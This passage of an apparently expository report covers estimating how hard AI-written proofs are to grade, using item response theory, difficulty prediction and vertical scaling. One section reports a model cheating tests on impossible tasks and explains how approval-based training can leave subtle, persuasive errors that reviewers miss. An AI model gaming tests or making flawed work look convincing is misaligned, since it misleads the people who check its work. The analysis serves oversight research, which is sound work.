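So far, each proof has had one difficulty for everybody. The summary-rating study by Cong and colleagues gave some reason to doubt this. Its main comparison was between eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) and 17 LLMs, who rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The exact formula for residual hardness is

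residual hardness = average of |actual rating − expected rating| over the raters

Residual hardness is the average gap between the ratings a summary receives and the ratings the many-facet model expects, given the summary's quality and each rater's severity. Suppose the model expects a 4 from each of four raters. If they give 2, 5, 3 and 5, the gaps are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and residual hardness is 1.25. If they all give 4, it is 0, even if an expert with more time would have found a serious error and given a 2. Residual hardness can therefore be lowest on summaries where every rater misses the same error.

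For whole summaries, the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.372 and residual hardness at 0.283. For single criteria, residual hardness correlated at only 0.145. The difference between the groups also varied by criterion. If a rating counts as hard when its hardness is above the group's own median, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for LLMs and 51% for humans, compared with 35% and 57% for coherence. The consistency result is probably more relevant to the panel, because checking a summary against its article is more like checking a proof than judging whether it reads well is.

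Noise may explain part of the low correlation. An average over eight people is imprecise, and random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. If each measure had a reliability of 0.4, even perfect underlying agreement would produce a correlation of only 0.4, and the observed 0.145 would correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.36. Comparing two halves of the same group would show how much of the gap is noise. But the correlation stayed low when Cong and colleagues left out poorly fitting raters, and it rose only to 0.170 when they fitted one model to both groups instead of one to each.

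IRT does not guarantee that a difficulty estimated for one group will hold for another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that IRT parameters depend on the population that produced the data. Suppose a proof has a difficulty of 1 for LLMs and 3 for mathematicians, on a common scale with no guessing floor. If we used the LLMs' difficulty, we would predict that a mathematician of ability 2 has a 73% chance of judging the proof correctly, when the real chance is 27%.

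The panel can test for this on its keyed proofs. It would estimate difficulties from the LLMs' verdicts alone, use them to predict which proofs the mathematicians misjudge, and then do the reverse. If the predictions are poor, it needs a separate difficulty scale and accuracy curve for each group. Those would be hard to estimate for the mathematicians, because there are few of them and each can read only a limited number of hard proofs.

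## Estimating the difficulty of items that nobody can grade

To predict a grader's accuracy on an ungradable proof, the panel needs the proof's grading difficulty, but IRT can't estimate it from verdicts nobody can score. Suppose 15 of 20 graders accept a proof, and all 20 have an ability of 0. The Rasch model gives a difficulty of −1.1 if the proof is correct, because 75% of the verdicts are then right, and 1.1 if it is flawed, because only 25% are.

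Simpler measures of difficulty also require an answer key. For example, *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines a question's difficulty as the share of a reference group of LLMs that answer it wrongly. Some statistical models infer the correct verdicts and the difficulties together from patterns of agreement, but they require strong assumptions. Otherwise, the panel needs something it can observe without a key, and a rule for converting that observation into a difficulty, learned from proofs that do have a key.

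### Predicting difficulty from features

In 1973 the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, an extension of the Rasch model that builds an item's difficulty from the mental operations the item requires:

b = (feature 1 × weight 1) + (feature 2 × weight 2) + … + constant

In a typical application, such as the one in *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model*, each feature is the number of times an item calls for a particular operation. The analyst lists the features of some keyed items, and software estimates the weight of each feature from people's scored responses. The analyst can then calculate a new item's difficulty from its features, without any responses to it. The calculation is right only if the list includes every feature that affects difficulty and difficulty is the weighted sum of those features.

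The table applies the model to three proofs, with invented weights of 0.2 per page and 0.5 per result that the proof cites without proving, and a constant of −1.

| Proof | Pages | Cited results | Predicted difficulty | Predicted accuracy for a grader of ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, keyed | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 94% |
| Olympiad, keyed | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Research, ungradable | 9 | 3 | 2.3 | 43% |

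The model can work very well on tests whose questions follow a formula. In *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task*, the predicted difficulties correlated at 0.94 with those from an ordinary Rasch model, so the features accounted for about 88% of the variance in difficulty. A statistical test still rejected the model, because the model assumes that features explain difficulty completely. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) describes a version with a random error term, which lets items with the same features differ in difficulty. The panel should use that version, because the original would make the predictions look far too certain.

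The difficulty of ordinary exam questions is much harder to predict. In 2024, 17 teams competed to predict the difficulty of questions from the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports that the winner's typical error was 0.299. Guessing the average difficulty every time would have given an error of 0.311 and ranked 16th of the 43 entries. Xiong and colleagues did better by adding LLMs' judgements and answers to the features used for prediction. They also tested their method on PANCE, the exam for US physician assistants.

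| Test | Method | Typical error, as a share of the constant guess's |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | Fischer's model | 34% |
| Reading test for US teachers | Features of the text and task | 59% |
| USMLE, 2024 | Winning entry | 96% |
| USMLE, 2026 | Features plus LLM judgements and answers | 89% |
| PANCE, 2026 | Features plus LLM judgements and answers | 87% |

The top two rows make their methods look better than they are, because they show how well features fit items whose difficulty was already known. The medical results come from items held back for testing. On PANCE, where the difficulties come from a Rasch model, the typical error was still about one unit, so when the predicted accuracy is 73%, the real accuracy could be 50%.

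More data may not help much. An earlier study with 12,038 USMLE questions reached a correlation of only 0.32. Its explanation was that the exam's writing rules forbid padding, needless complexity and misleading details, so a question's wording reveals little about its difficulty. LLM-written proofs may pose a similar problem if they share a polished style.

All these studies predict how hard questions are to answer. Cong and colleagues came closer to predicting grading difficulty by trying to predict which ratings of news summaries would be hard for LLMs but easy for people. Their features included the lengths of the article and summary and the number of digits and negations. Their model had an AUROC of 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of ranking a random rating of this kind above a random rating of the other kind. A constant guess scores 0.5.

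### Rating what a task demands

A proof's page count is easy to measure but only loosely related to what makes the proof hard to check. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* instead has an LLM rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities (such as logical reasoning), knowledge of particular fields, and complications (such as how unusual the question is and how much material it contains). Each level of a scale has a written description and three examples.

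The ratings, along with a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, go into a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees. The researchers train one forest for each LLM on its past successes and failures, and use it to predict that LLM's chance of answering a new question correctly. This method does not use a single difficulty scale. It works only if the rating scales cover what makes questions hard, the rater can recognise demands that it might not be able to meet itself, and the link between demands and success stays the same on new material.

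The paper tested 15 LLMs on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The table gives averages that count the more accurate LLMs more heavily.

| Questions to predict | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, average accuracy as a constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The predicted chances were also close to the real success rates, differing by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. This is the best evidence that such predictions can stay accurate on new material. A panel would need to write new scales for the demands of checking a proof, but nothing in the method seems to rule that out.

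However, the paper withheld whole benchmarks rather than the hardest questions, so most of the withheld questions probably had demands within the range seen in training. The researchers say that their data leave parts of that range uncovered and contain too few extremely hard questions. Even at level 5, the best LLMs succeeded fairly often. To draw curves of accuracy against demand, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20, assumed that accuracy there would be zero, and gave the point half the total weight, so the hard end of each curve is partly an assumption. A random forest also can't extend a trend beyond its training data. If a proof is more demanding than anything in that data, the forest's prediction will be close to its predictions for the most demanding proofs there.

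### Asking experts or LLMs how hard an item looks

The panel could also ask people or LLMs how hard each proof looks to grade. It can convert their ratings or rankings into difficulties by seeing how the same judges rate keyed proofs. This works only if the judges can see what makes a proof hard to grade.

Experts are only moderately good at estimating a question's difficulty, even when they know the answer. In *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025), three researchers rated the difficulty of 769 quantum science questions from 1 to 5. LLMs' accuracy fell as the ratings rose, but it did not differ significantly between levels 2 and 3, and one question that the experts called easy had an average accuracy of 29%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that such ratings mostly reflect what people find hard, which often differs from what LLMs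 find hard.

Earlier LLMs were worse at judging difficulty. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025) asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 programming problems as easy, medium or hard, with explicit numbers such as limits on input size removed. GPT-4o matched the labels on the problems' website 38% of the time and called 83% of the hard problems easy. Only 385 of the problems were hard, so always choosing whichever of "easy" and "medium" was more common would have been right at least 39% of the time. A conventional program reached 86%, but one of its main inputs was the share of submitted solutions that passed, which a panel can't know for items that nobody can grade.

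Newer models do better. Xiong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to rate each medical question once, and its ratings had rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with the real difficulties on the two exams. They got similar results by combining smaller models' answers and judgements, mainly judgements of which of two questions was harder. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave most of the benefit. Extra comparisons couldn't make a weak judge accurate. One small model gave the same answer whichever question came first for 82% of the PANCE pairs, but was right only 53% of the time.

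Comparisons seem well suited to the panel, because judges can compare an ungradable proof with keyed proofs of known grading difficulty. If they find it harder to grade than some and easier than others, they can place it on the scale. But if they always find it harder than the hardest keyed proof, the comparisons can't show how far beyond the end of the scale it is.

A bigger problem is that judges can only report the difficulties they notice. A proof with a well-hidden flaw looks easy to grade to everyone who misses the flaw. In the medical studies, an LLM could misjudge a question's difficulty without being misled in the same way as the examinees. But on the proof panel, the same things would probably fool both the graders and the people and LLMs rating difficulty.

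### Using solving difficulty instead

The difficulty of solving a problem is often easier to measure than the difficulty of grading an answer to it. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collected the official error rates for 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, which about half a million people take each year. It then tested how well two measures of difficulty explained the average accuracy of AI models on each question. Predicting the same accuracy for every question would explain none of the variance.

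| Measure | Variance explained, models answering at once | Variance explained, models reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|
| Students' error rate | 27% | 18% |
| Points assigned by the examiners | 15% | 5% |

Measured human performance was clearly more informative than the examiners' point values, though it left most of the variation unexplained. Its drawback for the panel is that an error rate requires an answer key, and a research problem that everyone has failed to solve has an error rate of 100% whether it is slightly or vastly too hard.

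Working time can be used to estimate an item's difficulty without an answer key. The length of an LLM's attempt could also serve as a rough measure, because models that reasoned at length wrote more on questions that students found harder, with a correlation of 0.59. Either measure helps only if problems that are harder to solve also have answers that are harder to grade.

Some tasks are hard to solve but easy to grade. Finding the prime factors of 8051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8051. With much larger numbers, finding the factors may be practically impossible, while a computer can check them instantly. Similarly, a counterexample to a conjecture can take years to find and minutes to verify. Estimating grading difficulty from solving difficulty would make both tasks seem much harder to grade than they are.

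The opposite happens when someone answers an easy question badly, as in the earlier example of a rambling forty-page solution to a school exercise. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared solving and checking on very hard mathematics by having three LLMs write solutions and then judge each of their own steps. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, though on a few the share was smaller. A model that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so its two scores would be identical. The result therefore shows only that the models usually judged better than they would have by approving everything.

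*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, in which 15 LLMs attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning and graded solutions to them. It measured solving difficulty by how often the LLMs solved each problem. As problems got harder, graders wrongly rejected more of the correct solutions, but their ability to catch flawed solutions did not vary consistently with solving difficulty.

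Graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and their own answers were more often wrong on harder problems, which plausibly explains the false rejects. In the hard group, 39% of the false rejects involved this kind of mistake. Models trained to reason at length showed the same pattern on correct solutions but a different one on flawed solutions.

How hard a problem is to solve may therefore predict false rejects reasonably well but false accepts poorly, which is another reason to fit separate curves for correct and flawed proofs.

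### Why rules learned on keyed proofs may fail

A rule learned from keyed proofs may be accurate on other keyed proofs but fail on ungradable ones. The simplest reason is that the ungradable proofs have features outside the range the panel has observed. Suppose the panel's keyed proofs are 2 to 10 pages long and cite no outside results. In the invented example below, one rule adds 0.2 to the difficulty for each page, and the other adds a fixed amount each time the length doubles.

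| Pages | Difficulty, fixed amount per page | Difficulty, fixed amount per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 11.0 | 2.8 |

The rules never differ by more than about 0.3 on the keyed proofs, which is smaller than the typical error of most prediction methods. For a 60-page proof, they differ by more than 8. A grader of ability 3 would have about a 55% chance of judging that proof correctly under one rule and almost no chance under the other.

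Competing rules can agree closely on real tests. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* compared two lists of the mental operations needed to continue a series of numbers. The item difficulties derived from the two lists correlated at 0.98, even though a statistical test strongly favoured one list. The choice of list hardly matters for predicting the difficulty of items like those in the study, but it could matter a great deal for items that use the operations in new combinations.

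Ungradable proofs may also contain kinds of error that no keyed proof contains. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), an LLM searches for relevant features by reading questions alongside their measured difficulties. A panel could do the same with keyed proofs, but the search would only find features that matter among those proofs. If none of them relies on an unconfirmed result from another paper, the panel can't use them to estimate how much difficulty such reliance adds.

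Selection is harder to deal with, because proofs lack keys partly for the same reasons they are hard to grade. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all proofs are clear and half are murky, that no listed feature captures this difference, and that referees can settle only proofs with a difficulty of 2 or less.

| Length | Difficulty if clear | Difficulty if murky | Average, all proofs | Average, keyed proofs |
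|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 2 | 4 (no key) | 3 | 2 |

Length adds 2 to a proof's difficulty, but among the keyed proofs it seems to add only 1, because the only long proofs with keys are clear. The rule would give a long ungradable proof a difficulty of 2 when its real difficulty is 4. For a grader of ability 2, the predicted accuracy is 50% and the real accuracy is 12%. Testing the rule on a random sample of keyed proofs would not reveal the problem, since the murky long proofs are missing from that sample too.

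The panel could reduce this error by paying for keys to a few long, unclear proofs that referees would normally give up on. Even one such proof in the example would show that length matters more than the other keyed proofs suggest. The keyed set would still lack the proofs that referees can't settle no matter how much the panel pays.

### Answers optimised for approval

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to think that the difficulty of grading an answer depends on how the answer was produced, as well as on the text itself. They write about AI systems that do AI safety research, but their argument applies to any work that people can't judge reliably.

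Developers often train an AI system by rewarding answers that human reviewers approve of. When reviewers catch an error, the system gets less reward and learns to avoid errors of that kind, but an error they miss doesn't reduce the reward, so training doesn't correct it. The errors that remain after training are therefore mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, if reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and training removes errors in the same proportions, then 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones remain.

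| | Proofs with an obvious error | Proofs with a subtle error | Share of flawed proofs that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 35% |

Training has helped by reducing both the number of flawed proofs and the number that reviewers miss (from 26 to 17). But the reviewers are now much less accurate on the flawed proofs that remain, though their skill has not changed. If training also teaches the system to make bad arguments more persuasive, reviewers could also miss more flawed proofs.

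Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose an AI system writes many proofs and submits only those that a particular LLM accepts. If that LLM always gives the same proof the same verdict, it will accept every flawed proof submitted, so its accuracy on those proofs will be zero.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make "alien" mistakes, which reviewers miss because people rarely make them. In their example, an AI doing research names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the AI being tested. The mistake is easy to fix, but a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

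How hard a wrong answer is to detect can depend heavily on which model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that one grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both rates come from the same set of problems, so the difficulty of solving them can't explain the gap, which is about 2.3 logits of grading difficulty in a Rasch model. The weaker model tended to contradict itself or make other surface errors, while the stronger one made mistakes early and then reasoned consistently from them.

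This result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in ability as well as training. A more capable model might make subtler errors even if nobody had rewarded it for approval. Whatever the cause, two proofs with the same length, subject and number of citations can differ widely in grading difficulty because different systems wrote them. A rule learned from proofs by last year's models may therefore underestimate how hard this year's proofs are to grade.

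It is less clear how strongly the argument applies to mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues themselves list proving a mathematical result as a task with clear standards of success. If developers reward only proofs that Lean accepts, a persuasive but incorrect proof gets no reward. The pressure toward persuasive errors is stronger when people or LLMs grade written proofs during training, and probably strongest for safety arguments, which have no equivalent of Lean.

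### Anchors made under the same pressure

The panel can measure part of this effect by making keyed proofs the same way as the ungradable ones. It would choose problems whose proofs experts or Lean can check, have the same AI system write the proofs, and apply the same training and selection. Experts would then find the errors, and the panel would measure how often its graders catch them. If the graders do worse on these proofs than on others with similar features, the panel can add a term for the proof's source to Fischer's model.

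Bowkis and colleagues suggest tests that would fit this plan. In one, specialists supply the keys for tasks that only they can judge, and non-specialists serve as the panel. In another, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. The first team knows where the errors are, so the keys are reliable.

Neither kind of anchor covers everything. If experts write the keys, they may miss the errors that are hardest to spot, so the panel would overestimate its graders' accuracy on the errors it was meant to study. Errors that an AI hides on request avoid that problem, but they may not resemble unintended errors that went unnoticed because they were convincing.

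The pressure to win approval may also have different effects on harder problems. A system can win approval with a correct proof if it can find one, but otherwise it needs a flawed proof that looks convincing. Bowkis and colleagues cite a programming example in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when the task was impossible. Anchors must be solvable enough for someone to check, so they may contain too few convincing errors. If an AI system produces an argument that no human can follow, experts can't supply a comparable anchor.

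## Vertical scales and what happens when links are chained

Almost any grader who can referee a research paper will judge school proofs correctly, so school proofs make poor anchors for research proofs. Schools have a similar problem linking mathematics tests for grade 3 (ages 8 and 9) and grade 8 (ages 13 and 14). They handle it by linking each grade's test to the next, which produces a vertical scale, a single scale across tests of rising difficulty. A panel could try to link easy proofs to its hardest ones in the same way, one level at a time.

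### How schools link the grades

*Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010) describes three ways to collect the data. In the common-item design, tests for adjacent grades share some items, which serve as anchors. The testing agency chooses a base grade and links the others to it in a chain. If the base is grade 5, the agency places grade 7 scores on the grade 6 scale, then uses the items common to grades 5 and 6 to move both onto the grade 5 scale. Many US states use this design because it fits into ordinary testing.

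In the equivalent-groups design, the agency randomly assigns pupils to take either their own grade's test or an adjacent grade's. As in any random-groups design, the tests need no items in common. Agencies rarely use this design because it gives many pupils a test meant for another grade.

In the third design, every pupil takes the test for their own grade and a scaling test that covers the content of all the grades. This design is the hardest of the three to carry out, and younger pupils face many questions on material they have not been taught. But it is the only one that ranks pupils from all grades on a single test. For the proof panel, a scaling test would be a set of keyed proofs that every grader reads, ranging from school exercises to the hardest proofs that referees can settle.

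The agency then either calibrates the grades separately and chains the links, or calibrates them all at once (concurrent calibration). According to Tong and Kolen, concurrent calibration gives more stable results when the IRT model holds. Separate calibration was more accurate in studies where the model did not hold, and it lets the agency see whether a common item behaves differently in two grades.

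The two approaches hardly differ under ideal conditions. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated 1,000 pupils in each of four grades, with ten items shared by each pair of adjacent grades, and generated their answers from the Rasch model.

| Grade | True average ability | Separate calibration, chained | Concurrent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
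| 5 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The errors in the three links were about +0.02, −0.03 and 0.00, so they largely cancelled. Real tests don't fit the model this well.

### How the choices change the answer

In a 2007 study, Tong and Kolen compared vertical scaling methods on a real set of achievement tests and on simulated data. Whether they scored pupils by the number of correct answers or by which answers were correct made little difference to the pattern of growth. The way they estimated ability mattered more. The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability that makes a pupil's answers most probable. The main alternative, the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate, averages over all plausible abilities, which pulls each pupil's estimate towards the group's average and makes the estimates less spread out.

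Some methods assume a pattern of growth. The developers of the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, for example, decide how much the median pupil should gain each year before making the scale. They currently assume that yearly gains get smaller and that pupils become more varied, so the scale can't be evidence for either pattern.

Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008), in *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*, tested how much the choices matter by building eight vertical scales from the same reading tests. They used answers from Colorado pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 2003 and 2006, with about 56,000 pupils per grade and year. Adjacent tests shared 9 to 20 multiple-choice items and up to four written ones. The eight scales covered every combination of three choices. The model was either Rasch-type or three-parameter, each extended to items worth several points; calibration was either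 separate or a hybrid of separate and concurrent; and ability was estimated by either EAP or maximum likelihood (ML).

| Model | Calibration | Ability estimate | Gain, grades 3 to 7 (scale units) | Gain, grades 3 to 4 (standard deviations) | Spread in grade 3 | Spread in grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch-type | Separate | EAP | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Rasch-type | Separate | ML | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
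| Rasch-type | Hybrid | EAP | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Rasch-type | Hybrid | ML | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three-parameter | Separate | EAP | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Three-parameter | Separate | ML | 1.08 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Three-parameter | Hybrid | EAP | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Three-parameter | Hybrid | ML | 1.06 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

All eight scales are defensible, and the state itself used the one that combines a three-parameter model, separate calibration and EAP. Yet the gain between grades 3 and 4 ranges from 0.31 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the scale. When Briggs and colleagues used the scales to judge how much schools had added to pupils' progress, 271 of 941 schools came out above average in grade 4 on one scale and 207 on another.

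The order of the schools was more stable, and their estimated effects correlated at 0.79 or better between any two scales. *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling* (Briggs and Weeks, 2009) likewise concluded that the choice of scale hardly affects the order of schools but can greatly affect the precision of the estimates. A panel could therefore trust a vertical scale's ranking of proofs by difficulty more than the distances between them, but it needs those distances to extend an accuracy curve.

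Even the choice of common items can change the distances. In *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, which used data from a mathematics test for grades 3 to 7, pupils appeared to grow much more from one grade to the next when the linking items came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower one. A mixture gave results in between. One plausible reason is that teaching improves pupils' answers more on new material than on material they already knew. A panel linking school proofs to olympiad proofs would face the same choice between hard school proofs and easy olympiad ones as common items.

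### Why scales shrink

On many IRT scales, pupils' abilities appear to vary less in higher grades, an effect known as scale shrinkage. It surprised psychometricians, since one might expect strong pupils to pull further ahead. Yen (1985), in *Increasing Item Complexity*, reports that when analysts apply the three-parameter model to tests covering a wide range of difficulty, the harder tests often show less variation in both ability and item difficulty, and higher discrimination. If the same shrinkage happened with proofs, the panel would place the hardest ones too close to the merely hard ones.

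Yen suspected that harder items are also more complex and draw on several skills at once. A one-skill model has to compress those skills into one number, and how it compresses them changes as the mixture of skills changes. Yen derived an approximate relationship between the one-skill model and a model with several skills, and it predicted the shrinkage in several sets of simulated data.

Camilli (1988) showed in *Scale Shrinkage and the Estimation of Latent Distribution Parameters* that scales can shrink even when a test measures only one skill. Camilli studied falls in variation between autumn and spring within a grade. When items are much too easy or too hard for the pupils, ability estimates become noisy and biased, and the distortion grows with the mismatch. A pupil who gets everything right or wrong has no maximum-likelihood estimate at all. Camilli proposed estimating the distribution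 of true abilities directly instead of measuring the spread of individual estimates.

Other evidence is mixed. Skaggs and Lissitz (1988), in *Effect of examinee ability on test equating invariance*, found three equating methods reasonably unaffected by examinees' ability in every condition they tried. They concluded that multiple skills probably explain why links fail to hold across groups in real data, which favours Yen's kind of explanation. Kim (2007), in *A comparison of calibration methods and proficiency estimators*, found that variation fell over the grades to a similar degree whichever ability estimate was used, so the choice of estimate was probably not the main cause.

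The Colorado results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Under the Rasch-type model with separate calibration, the spread of the maximum-likelihood estimates fell from 0.94 in grade 3 to 0.64 in grade 7, and more than half of the fall came between grades 3 and 4. Much of that early drop is probably measurement error. The grade 3 test had only 48 items, compared with about 84 in the later grades, and a shorter test makes maximum-likelihood estimates noisier and therefore more spread out. But noise cannot explain all of the decline, because a shorter test makes EAP estimates less spread out, and their spread also fell.

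The choice of model mattered more than either. With the three-parameter model, the spread changed little or rose, so we can't tell from the shrinkage alone whether Colorado's older pupils were really more alike in reading.

### When the skill changes from level to level

A grade 3 mathematics test is mostly arithmetic, while a grade 8 test includes algebra. Psychometricians call such a change construct shift. According to Briggs and colleagues, Martineau (2006) proved in *Distorting Value Added* that construct shift can dramatically distort estimates of how much teachers and schools contribute to pupils' progress.

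Construct shift is easy to miss in a chain because adjacent levels look similar. Suppose the skills that adjacent grades test correlate at 0.85, and each change of skill is unrelated to the earlier ones. The skills tested in grades 3 and 8, which are five links apart, then correlate at 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, so the two ends of the scale measure largely different things.

The same could easily happen with proofs. Checking a school proof mostly means following the algebra. For a research proof, a grader may also need to know whether a cited theorem applies, or whether a "standard argument" is in fact standard. A single ability could describe graders well on neighbouring levels but poorly predict how someone who is excellent at grading school proofs would do on research proofs.

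### A scale without a natural unit

On IRT scales, pupils' gains usually get smaller in higher grades. Bolt and Liao (2022), in *Item Complexity*, argue that the IRT model is a likely cause. Ordinary IRT curves are symmetric, so the chance of success two units above the halfway point is as far from 100% as the chance two units below is from 0%. When a pupil must get several steps right to answer an item, the real curve is not symmetric.

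For example, suppose an item has three independent steps, each following a Rasch curve with the same difficulty. A pupil's chance of getting the whole item right is the cube of the chance for one step. Two units of ability below the halfway point, the chance is 4%. Two units above it, the chance is 90%, whereas a symmetric curve would give 96%. On a symmetric Rasch curve, the rise from 4% to 50% would count as a gain of 3.2 units and the rise from 50% to 90% as a gain of only 2.2, although both real gains are two units, so able pupils would appear to have slowed down. Verifying a long proof also requires getting many steps right, so a panel that used symmetric curves could underestimate how far apart its best graders are.

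There is a deeper problem, because even a model that fits perfectly does not determine the size of a unit. The Rasch model says the same thing about every pupil and every item if we replace each ability and difficulty by its exponential and write

P = X / (X + Y)

where X = exp(ability) and Y = exp(difficulty). The table shows both versions of the scale for pupils at the true averages in Briggs's simulation.

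| Grade | Ability | Gain | exp(ability) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0 | | 1.00 | |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 4.06 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 6.05 | 1.99 |

Growth slows on the first scale and speeds up on the second, but no possible pupil answers would favour one scale over the other. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* examines the common claim that IRT scores have equal intervals, meaning that a one-point gain represents the same amount of learning anywhere on the scale. Soland (2017) notes in *The practical consequences of treating an ordinal scale as interval* that after even a mild nonlinear transformation, at most one of the original and transformed scales can have equal intervals.

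This affects any attempt to extend a trend. If a panel reasons that research proofs must be about as far above olympiad proofs as olympiad proofs are above school proofs, its answer depends on which version of the scale it uses. It doesn't affect a prediction for a grader and a proof whose positions are both known, since P is the same on either version.

### How errors build up along a chain

Getting from grade 3 to grade 8 takes five links. If each has a standard error of 0.10 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the whole chain is

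√(5 × 0.10²) = 0.22

Now suppose each link is also biased by 0.05 in the same direction, perhaps because the agency always takes its common items from the lower grade. These biases add up to 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The total is larger than the chain's standard error, even though each bias is half the size of a link's standard error.

The standard error does not include this bias, because it measures only how much the result would vary if the agency repeated the exercise with new pupils, and the bias would be the same every time. A 95% confidence interval around the chained result would therefore contain the true value only about 80% of the time. Collecting more data would narrow the interval without reducing the bias. With sixteen times as many pupils, the chain's standard error would fall to about 0.06, and the interval would contain the true value less than 1% of the time.

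Errors in the unit multiply across links. In the earlier example of an anchor link, noise lowered A, the factor that converts one scale's unit to the other's, by 10%. Five links with the same error would shrink distances at the top of the chain to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of their true size.

Concurrent calibration avoids chaining separate estimates, but it assumes that one model with a single ability fits every grade. A better safeguard is to link distant grades directly, for example by giving some items to both grade 5 and grade 8, and compare the result with the chained link. If the two differ by much more than their standard errors, something in the chain is biased.

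### A ladder of graders

A panel might extend its answer keys to harder proofs in stages. It would find graders who do well on school proofs, where real keys exist, and have them judge olympiad proofs. Their verdicts would then serve as the key for choosing graders to judge the next level, and so on up to the hardest research proofs.

In the invented example below, the chosen grader at each level matches the keys on 95% of the proofs. The example also assumes, generously, that graders are just as accurate one level up.

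| Level | Agreement with the keys | True accuracy if disagreements are random | Possible range of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real keys) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90.5% | 90–100% |
| 3 | 95% | 86.5% | 85–100% |
| 4 | 95% | 82.8% | 80–100% |
| 5 | 95% | 79.5% | 75–100% |

At level 2, 5% of the keys are wrong. If the new grader repeats all those mistakes and misgrades another 5% of the proofs, its true accuracy is 90%. If it disagrees with the keys only where they are wrong, its true accuracy is 100%. Agreement is 95% in both cases, so the panel can't tell them apart, and the range of possible accuracies gets wider at each level.

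The ladder could therefore improve on its starting point, but the panel chooses graders by how often they match the keys, which can favor less accurate graders that repeat the keys' mistakes. Suppose 10% of the keys at some level are wrong. One candidate is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the keys, so it matches 86% of the keys. Another repeats every mistake in the keys and makes its own on another 5% of the proofs. It is right only 85% of the time but matches 95% of the keys, so the panel promotes it over the first. Such a candidate might well appear if the panel's LLMs had similar training.

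Accuracy would probably also fall as the proofs got harder. If each grader is 3 percentage points less accurate on proofs one level harder, the worst-case accuracy at level 5 is 63% instead of 75%, and agreement with the keys can still be 95% at every level.

The shared mistakes also distort the difficulty scale. A grader who matches 95% of the keys but is right on only 75% of the proofs makes those proofs look about 1.8 units easier on a Rasch scale than they are. Other graders who make the same mistakes also make the proofs look too easy, so their results seem to confirm the error.

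A vertical scale for schools is safer than the ladder in one important way, because each grade's test has its own answer key. A poor link between grades 3 and 4 may misplace grade 8 pupils on the scale, but it won't cause anyone to mark a correct grade 8 answer as wrong. On the ladder, a mistake at one level can change what counts as correct at every level above it, and the top level has no real key that could reveal the mistake.

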